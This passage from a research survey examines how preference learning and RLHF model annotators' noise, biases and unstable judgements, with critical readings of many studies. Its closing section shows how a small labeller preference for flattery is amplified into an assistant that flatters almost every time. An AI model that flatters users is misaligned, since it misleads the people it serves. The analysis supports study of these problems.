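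Their argument covers only rules that judge an answer by its own utilities. Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret, where a group's regret is how much it loses compared with getting its favourite. The constants cancel in that difference. In the 70/30 example, this rule gives B 91% of the time and A 9%, so neither side loses more than 0.09 on average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats average utility as one of several possible goals, alongside limiting harm and removing the incentive to misreport preferences. Under the Borda rule, for example, an annotator may gain by marking down a strong rival to their favourite answer. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient".

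Even as a necessary condition, it makes more sense for differences in taste, such as how long a summary should be, than for the earlier case of 60 people out of 100 choosing a wrong answer. In that case all 100 want the truth, so there are no competing interests to average.

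## Experiments with simulated people whose preferences are known

The proofs about choosers and populations show what could go wrong in some case, but rarely how much goes wrong in a typical one. To measure that, researchers fix a true reward and program a simulated person to pursue it with a chosen bias or amount of noise. They then use a learning method to infer the reward from the person's choices. Finally, they compare the inferred reward with the true one, or have an assistant act on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it collects.

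With real people, researchers have no known preferences to compare the inferred ones with. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people to state their reward doesn't help, because the same biases may affect what they say. The weakness of simulation is that researchers invent the biases, so an experiment can show how well a method handles a certain mistake but not whether real people make it. A real person has a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has described yet, while a simulated person usually has one that never changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed people's behaviour stays fixed over time, even when it modelled their mistakes.

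### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested whether a learner could work out a person's biases from data. The simulated people walked around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One person planned perfectly. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw temptation. One looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. Each of these six also had a version with added Boltzmann noise, making twelve in total.

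Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which turns a person's wants into actions. In one version of the test, 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations came with the true rewards, so the network could learn how the person planned before inferring the rewards behind the other 1,000. In another version, none of the demonstrations came with rewards. Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. For comparison, they also trained the network to plan perfectly or with Boltzmann noise and kept it fixed while inferring the rewards. The table gives the share of the available reward that an assistant collected by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the twelve people.

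| Learner's assumption about the person | Share of available reward collected |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a perfect starting point | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the assumption that people plan fairly well, the learner predicted their behaviour best but recovered almost nothing of what they wanted. Choosing among the five learners by their predictions alone would therefore have selected the one that was worst at recovering preferences. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this learner predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from perfect planning.

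Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the rewards inferred from the behaviour of the simulated person who planned perfectly earned 98.1% of the maximum, against about 87% with a learned planner. They concluded that this loss dwarfs the benefit of learning the biases. That is true for the people who chose without noise, for whom the exact planner usually scored higher whatever the bias. But the exact planner didn't account for noise, and it scored only 8.7% on the person whose sole fault was random error. Its average over all twelve people was 71.9%, below both of the successful learned planners. Ignoring noise therefore did far more damage here than ignoring any of the biases. The test made biases easier to cope with, because a biased person who still ends up on the best square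 shows the learner where it is.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

A learner that knows a person's bias can sometimes infer more from biased choices than from perfect ones. Chan and colleagues prove this with a choice between an option worth 0 and one worth some positive whole number θ. A perfectly rational person always takes the second option, so the learner can't tell how large θ is. With β = 1, a noisily rational person takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2, so a learner that knows β can work out θ from the frequency. Noisy users were easier to serve than error-free ones in the 70/30 example for the same reason, because their choices carried information about strength of feeling. The learner needs many more choices as θ grows, and telling a θ of 8 from a θ of 9 would take tens of thousands.

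Short-sightedness can help in a similar way. In a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge into the right-hand lane, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the weight. One who planned three steps ahead did the same unless speed mattered a lot, in which case the car left the road to overtake. The short-sighted driver's choices gave a learner that knew the planning horizon about half of the information needed to identify the weight, compared with 0.3% from the far-sighted driver's choices. Chan and colleagues also tried eight kinds of irrationality on small random decision problems. For every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses, a learner that knew the bias did better at some strength of the bias than it did with perfect choices.

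The results were much worse when the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues measured error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true reward. By this measure, keeping the initial guess could be better than learning. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to figure in their planning. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one. With 64 possible rewards, a learner that gives each the same probability has an error of 4.2, while one that gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000 has an error of 6.9. The measure penalizes false confidence heavily, so a bad score doesn't always mean that an assistant would act badly. Hong and colleagues later found that errors grow gradually as people depart from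 the assumed model, but the error can still grow larger than that of the initial guess.

In many cases, the learner did better when it assumed the right general kind of bias than when it assumed noisy rationality, even if it assumed the wrong strength of bias or the wrong form of short-sightedness.

### Estimating β from people's mistakes

If nobody knows which biases people have, a developer can at least measure how error-prone they are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this with a calibration stage, in which the person pursues a reward the learner already knows. The learner picks the rationality parameter β that best explains the person's mistakes, then uses it to infer unknown rewards. In simulations on a grid of coloured tiles, this fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. The default of β = 1 did much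 worse when people were noisier than this value implies, but did little harm when they were more careful.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it because the learner then treats mistakes as stronger evidence than they are. If the person picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × d). For d = 2, this limit is 14% at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 5, so a single mistake can lead the learner to nearly rule out the true reward. If the person picks the best option, the true reward stays among the most likely explanations at every β.

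This asymmetry does not transfer directly to language models. Ghosal and colleagues considered only rewards of one fixed overall size and inferred them from five pieces of feedback at a time. A reward model learns the scale of its rewards, so a developer can largely correct for a wrong β by tuning λ.

A fitted β can also partly compensate for a systematic bias. When simulated people were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to extreme moments, the assistant's average regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted one, on a scale where random behaviour scores 1. A learner with an exact model of both biases had a regret of 0.05. Fitting β didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. When that bias was strong, their behaviour didn't resemble noisily rational behaviour under any reward.

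Ghosal and colleagues then replaced the simulated people with seven real ones. The true reward was still known, because the screen told participants what each colour was worth. For each of five rewards, each participant steered a marker across the grid five times and compared five pairs of finished routes. Steering was deliberately difficult, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if nobody pressed a key, while the comparisons had no time limit. The learner fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β reduced regret for steering (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to perfect. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose the type of feedback (p = 0.0001), since it could then choose comparisons over the less reliable steering. The sample was small, and people may err differently when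 pursuing an assigned reward than when expressing their own preferences.

### A separate β for each comparison

Later methods give each labeller a separate β. The workshop paper *Relatively Rational* estimates these values together with the utilities that the labellers share. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) lets each worker's β run from −1, for someone who deliberately answers wrongly, through 0 for random answers to 1. Since choices don't determine the sign of β, such a method still has to assume that most workers try to answer correctly. It also can't detect an error that nearly all of them make, because workers who make the same mistake agree with one another and so appear reliable.

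Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every label. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label's rationality parameter is then

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. The reward model minimises −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)), and labels with a β near zero barely affect it.

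Horter and colleagues tried the method on two sets of questions. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with a psychologist to write the smaller set, which has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases. A typical problem of this kind describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) generated the larger set, which has 30,000 tests of 30 biases in managers' decisions. Horter and colleagues left out the tests of stereotyping and used the other 29,000.

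For each question, Horter and colleagues paired a sound answer with a biased one and wrote the preference labels themselves instead of using annotators. They normally labeled the biased answer as preferred three times and the sound one once. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, and counted how often the trained model picked the sound answer on test questions. On the larger set, Mistral-7B picked the sound answer 42.4% of the time before this training, while random guessing would average 50%.

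| Sound labels to biased labels | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varies at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, the models trained with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or drawn at random, did about as badly as the model trained with β = 1. Varying β with the judge's scores also helped a second model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. Training Mistral-7B this way did not noticeably change its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

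On the smaller set, training with fixed values of β gave 9 to 10% correct answers, and training with the judge's values gave 49.2%. The score with the judge's values was 8.3 points above the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions, the difference could be due to chance. The model trained on this set with the judge's values also scored 44.3% on anchoring questions from the larger set, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

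### Why no constant β could help

The failure of every fixed β follows from the loss function. Let g be the biased answer's score minus the sound answer's. For three biased labels and one sound label with the same β, the loss is

L(g) = −3 ln σ(βg) − ln σ(−βg)

Its slope is β(4σ(βg) − 3), which is zero when σ(βg) = 3/4. The fitted gap is therefore

g = ln 3 / β

This gap is positive for every positive β, so the biased answer always gets the higher score. A developer who distrusts the annotators might lower β for all the labels, but that only widens the gap, from 1.10 at β = 1 to 10.99 at β = 0.1. At the KL penalty that Horter and colleagues used, λ = 0.04, even a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the biased answer at the optimum by about 850 billion, so training turns a majority among the labels into near-unanimity in the model's answers. With equal numbers of labels the gap is ln 1 = 0,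 which explains why that model scored close to chance.

Now suppose the three biased labels have a rationality parameter of b and the sound label keeps a β of 1. The loss becomes

L(g) = −3 ln σ(bg) − ln σ(−g)

and its slope at g = 0 is (1 − 3b)/2. The loss curves upwards everywhere, so it has a single minimum, and a positive slope at zero means that the minimum lies at a negative g. The sound answer therefore gets the higher score exactly when 3b is below 1.

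| β on the three biased labels | β on the sound label | Score of the biased answer minus that of the sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.64 |

With five biased labels, b would have to be below 1/5. In the larger experiment, a label's β drops below 1/3 once the judge's score passes about 0.42, so a moderate score is enough to overturn a three-to-one majority.

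The reversal works only because β depends on which answer the label prefers. If β depended on the question alone, all four labels would share the same β, and the gap would again be ln 3 / β. Horter and colleagues tested this on the smaller set. With β based only on how likely the situation was to provoke a bias, the trained model gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed β. With β based only on the preferred answer, it gave 54.6%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general form of this limit. If each pair of answers has its own β, any utilities that rank every compared pair as the majority does can fit the choices exactly. Adding a bias term for each pair allows utilities that contradict the majority, but then every possible set of utilities fits, and choosing between them requires information beyond the choices.

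If β depends on which answer is chosen, the formula no longer describes how a person chooses, because the probabilities need not add up to 100%. In the last row of the table, it gives a 46% chance of choosing the biased answer and an 84% chance of choosing the sound one, a total of 130%. The method is better understood as a way of weighting labels, and Horter and colleagues call it a reweighting. Adding a constant pull towards long answers, as considered earlier, can also reverse a ranking, but the probabilities still add up to 100%.

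### What the judge contributes

The judge supplied nearly all the information about which answer was sound. With equal numbers of labels for each answer, the labels don't indicate which is sound, yet the trained model was right 82.7% of the time. That is close to the 82.2% of validation pairs in which the judge had identified the more biased answer. Adding more biased labels then increased the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge is right on 82 of 100 questions, about 82 sound labels keep their full weight. On the other 18 questions the biased labels keep theirs, for a total of 18 with one biased label per question, 54 with three and 90 with five. This probably explains much of the fall in accuracy from 82.7% to 53.5%. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, without the simulated people's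 labels, would be a more demanding comparison.

On the larger set, the judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose scores ran in the wrong direction for some kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores, and they chose k and θ by checking against the sound answers in a validation set. They describe the trained system as avoiding biases without "privileged information about the bias". But this calibration requires knowing the right answer to some of the questions and which bias each question tests, and comparisons from real users are not labelled by bias.

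For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model scored over 80 points higher than the model with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. A poor judge made nothing worse, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but the model with a fixed β averaged only 1.8%, so scores could hardly have fallen. Developers would do better not to train a model this way on a bias that the judge can't recognise.

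They also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The average gap in β was 1.84 times as large when the judge was right as when it was wrong at 83% accuracy, and 1.12 times as large at 57%. They did not retrain a model for this calculation, and it leaves out how often the judge errs and how many biased labels each error lets through. The differences between biases are therefore better evidence of what a weak judge does.

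A good judge isn't always enough either. On the smaller set, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased answer in 98.0% of pairs, yet the trained model chose the sound answer only about half the time, perhaps because it had about 164 training questions. Horter and colleagues expect language models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it. An older result from Zhong and colleagues on the same questions supports this. GPT-4 answered 33.2% correctly when it had to pick an option, and 79.0% when the prompt named the relevant bias and asked the model to look for it.

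Probability theory determines the correct answer to the Linda problem, but what counts as a sound answer is much less clear in the larger set. In its anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version of the question first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, and Malberg and colleagues measure bias by how the answers to the two versions differ. No share is correct in itself. Horter and colleagues treat the option with the least bias on this measure as the ground truth, so the 67.6% partly measures agreement with a scoring rule. The set also includes loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting, which may reflect a person's preferences as well as their errors.

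Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly chose risks paternalism. They defend this by saying they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Those experiments show that a bias exists, but not that it caused a particular choice. A manager who spends 90% of the budget on promotion may have been swayed by the 87% in the question, or may have good reasons for spending that much. The judge can't tell which, because it is given only the answer. Zhong and colleagues add that some biases are useful shortcuts. The simulation was designed so that every label preferring the biased answer was an error, so it can't show how often the method would overrule someone who actually preferred such an answer.

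## Studies of the people who supply the labels

Researchers program simulated people to have settled preferences. Methods that learn from real annotators usually assume settled preferences too, even when they allow for mistakes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded judgements don't express a preference, and that developers should find out which ones do before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research into how people answer questions and analyse two public sets of ratings.

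### Opinions formed by the question

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a group of Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart, but on one issue they agreed about equally well. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers now call the random answers non-attitudes, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Christopher Achen countered in 1975 that vague questions could make people with settled opinions look just as unstable.

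In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. No fixed pair of utilities explains both answers, because the bet with the higher utility should be chosen and also priced higher. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. A developer who collects both ratings and comparisons from the same annotators could likewise get two rankings of the same model responses.

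Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, based on whatever seems important at that moment. The wording of the question can change what seems important. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when the same facts are described as gains rather than losses, such as a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate.

### Four kinds of response

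Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds and recommend a different use for each.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Typical evidence | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a need to answer | Very different scores for the same item on different days | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | Different scores for the same request in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
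| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a faulty question | High scores for obvious failures, or scores that depend on the order of the options | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, perhaps not fully settled | Similar scores across days, wordings and orders | Train on it |

To test whether an annotator is consistent, a developer has to ask the same person more than once. The developer can repeat an item, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or check whether the person takes a consistent position on different items about the same value. These tests can't detect when annotators understand a question differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be perfectly consistent. Finding such differences requires interviews or statistical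 comparisons of how different groups respond to each item.

### The same answer scored twice

The first dataset, PRISM, contains conversations in which about 1,500 people scored language models' answers from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. They found 683 such pairs of scores, of which 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. In 71 of the 136, the two answers weren't identical, so the scores could reasonably differ. The researchers then kept only the 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model, and these scores differed by 35 points on average.

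They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could consider balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that just repeated the question, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

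The classification depends on the researchers' interpretation. They treated a large difference as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified this way. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political content, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude, although the paper argues that these problems are common in judgements about values. PRISM participants also see the first answer in a conversation beside other models' answers, so even a greeting's score may depend on those answers.

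Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, many of which have matching prompts but different answers. Scoring one model's answer 80 and another's 40 is not inconsistent. The 44 identical cases are better evidence of instability, but the paper doesn't report how often people gave an identical answer the same score.

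### The same request in different words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited online rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children. A language model wrote the prompts at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers chose many from the middle of the range because they expected people to disagree about them.

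No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of these pairs were the same request in different words.

| Request | Average rating of each wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
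| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Individuals were about equally unstable on the last two requests, but the effects on a reward model would be quite different. On the app question, people moved in both directions and the average barely changed, so collecting more labels would remove most of the error. On the reactor question, the average was 15 points lower when the prompt asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" by suppressing shutdown mechanisms than when it asked for steps to override the controls while ignoring alarms. Asking more people about only one wording wouldn't correct that. Perhaps the power-output wording sounds more like ordinary engineering. One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and somebody who considers the two reactor requests different wouldn't be making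 a mistake.

In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. People rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. Overall, the paper counts 240 of 673 pairs of PluriHarms ratings (36%) as inconsistent because they differ by at least 15 points. But in about 106 of those 240, someone correctly rated the worse prompt much higher.

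### Dropping the least consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether unstable annotators change the overall result. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of the person's ratings

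where each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A value near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how widely the person's ratings vary.

One paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. Its detailed results show smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the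 two. Many of the prompts are borderline, so using random halves might also have changed some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

A more serious problem with the measure is that prompts on one theme can range from innocent to dangerous. Suppose two people rate five prompts about children and five harmless prompts on other subjects. A strict person rates the prompts about children 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient person rates them 0, 10, 40, 80 and 100. Both rate the other five 0, 0, 5, 5 and 10. The strict person's measured inconsistency is about 0.01 and the lenient person's is about 1.4, even if each would repeat their own ratings exactly a week later.

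The same problem may partly explain why inconsistent annotators appeared more permissive. Across annotators, inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, but strict people may simply look more consistent on this measure. If so, dropping the lenient half would remove a point of view rather than noise. Age, education, politics and the other traits they tested did little to predict who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

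### A weak preference or no preference

Random-utility models already allow for people changing their answers. If an annotator prefers answer A to answer B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 puts A's utility ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, since the changes may reflect different but legitimate considerations. But they object that the model doesn't distinguish this person from someone with no preference or someone whose answers depend on wording or order.

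The first objection seems less serious when the goal is to rank answers. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators favour A in this way and the other 40 toss a coin. A wins 65% of the comparisons and its lead falls to about 0.62, but it still ranks first. The coin tosses mostly waste money and make the preference look weaker than it is. Wording and order can do more damage because they can push many people in the same direction, as the reactor prompts did. A developer could add a term for either influence to the choice model, but estimating that term requires data in which the wording or the order varies.

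Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same harm ratings as information about people's values. The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, and the annotators' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Safety models also predicted a person's ratings better after personalisation, which would be hard to explain if people made up their ratings afresh each time. Some of the improvement may come from learning that one person habitually uses higher numbers than another, but that habit is also stable from one rating to the next.

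### Judging outcomes or decisions

People can have stable preferences and still compare options in a way that doesn't match the training method's assumptions. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, for example, people judge the quality of decisions instead of adding up rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that this model fitted human choices better in the group's 2022 tests, and that the rewards learned with it were closer to the true ones.

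In the newer study, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose without changing what they want. They taught participants a delivery game in which a player loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. They then asked participants to compare short stretches of driving, encouraging some groups to judge by summed reward and others by regret. The table shows whether each group's choices moved closer to the intended rule than a control group's.

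| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

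In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other two groups answered which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". A further test added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. Researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with" to make them consider how much better off the vehicle ended up, including through luck. The question significantly moved people's choices towards regret instead, so a small change of wording can have an effect its designers don't expect.

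The p-values appear to treat every label as a separate observation, although each person supplied several dozen. They therefore probably overstate the certainty of results from nine or ten people. One comparison still supports Knox and colleagues' original finding. In the experiment with two games, regret described the untrained control group's labels better than summed reward described the labels of people trained to use it.

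Getting people to follow the assumed rule didn't always produce better rewards either. People trained in the original game to use summed reward gave labels that fitted the rule well, but the rewards inferred from those labels were worse than those inferred from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with summed reward. Their results matter mainly for agents that work through many steps, where the two rules can differ.

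### What annotators believe about the model

The regret model assumes that the AI acts perfectly after a decision, but an annotator may doubt that it can. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to drift should prefer the longer one.

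The researchers tested this with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The researchers recruited 259 people, but attention checks and other filters left 146, from whom they kept 46 per group. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence and averaged these for each person.

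People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more cautious average than one from the good-driving group about two thirds of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The filtering is a weakness because the opening video could have affected who passed the checks or how confident they felt.

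Simulations by Dandekar and colleagues suggest that annotators usually train an agent better when their beliefs about it are accurate. The simulated annotators judged an agent that sometimes took random actions on a grid with cliffs. When 30% of its actions were random, annotators who knew this trained it to an average score of −3.7, compared with −4.1 for annotators who thought it was perfect. But when 10% were random, the annotators who thought it was perfect trained it to a higher score, 3.1 compared with 1.5.

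People may choose differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing this after learning that their choices no longer trained anything.

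A model that measures utility by the money won would treat these refusals as mistakes, but the players may have been choosing what they wanted the AI to learn. Similarly, an annotator might enjoy a flattering answer but mark it down to discourage flattery. That label could be more useful to the developer than one that reports what the annotator enjoyed, as long as the developer knows which kind it is.

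### Tired and strained annotators

Fatigue is an obvious threat to stable judgement, but these studies contain little direct evidence about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why training participants to calculate regret didn't carry over to a second game. These participants reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to add up rewards. That supports the explanation, but the experiment didn't vary fatigue separately from the difficulty of the rule. Time pressure may also cause careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend flagging unusually fast work for review, but they didn't measure how speed affects the labels.

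Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing work may change what an annotator rewards, and that colleagues working under the same conditions may change in the same way. They propose an audit for this problem. Their paper contains definitions, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. The published evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes mostly from people who moderate harmful content, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers.

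The proposal's statistical argument is sound, though. Suppose rested annotators prefer a blunt, correct answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and strained annotators do so 40% of the time. If strained annotators supply 70% of the labels, the blunt answer wins only 46% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks it below the soothing one. Like other shared biases, this one would remain despite larger samples and checks of agreement between annotators. Testing the idea would require records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which preference datasets usually lack.

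### Changing the model or the questionnaire

A developer who finds such effects can account for them in the choice model or change how annotators work. The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* takes the first approach by adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to reflect how well an annotator's judgement is likely to match their real preferences, given what the annotator knows. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those produced by existing methods. The adjustment works with existing labels, so developers don't have to collect new ones, but it depends on a good estimate of when annotators are unreliable.

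Changing the questionnaire can supply the evidence for that estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, adding 500 repeated labels to a set of 10,000 raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. In a more thorough version, researchers also vary the wording of 10 to 15% of items. In the most expensive version, they question the same people again after a week or two and interview some of them about what they thought the question meant. For answers with several qualities, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of one overall score.

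For long tasks, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators how the current model behaves before asking for preferences. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer who hides the failures could steer people towards the result the developer wants. Teaching annotators a rule for choosing raises a similar concern. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check whether their training helped because they had set the true rewards themselves. With an ordinary annotator, a developer could confirm that the labels now fit the assumed model, but wouldn't know whether they better reflected what the annotator wants.

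## Biases measured in assistants trained on human feedback

An assistant can have a much stronger bias than the people who labelled its training data, because the optimum of RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ).

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a plain one, and 60% of labels favour the flattering one. With β = 1, the fitted gap is ln 1.5, as it was for the long answer that 60 of 100 people preferred. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by

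exp(ln 1.5 / λ) = 1.5^(1/λ)

At λ = 0.1 this is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the assistant flatters 98% of the time.

| Labels favouring flattery | Flattering answers at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.99% |

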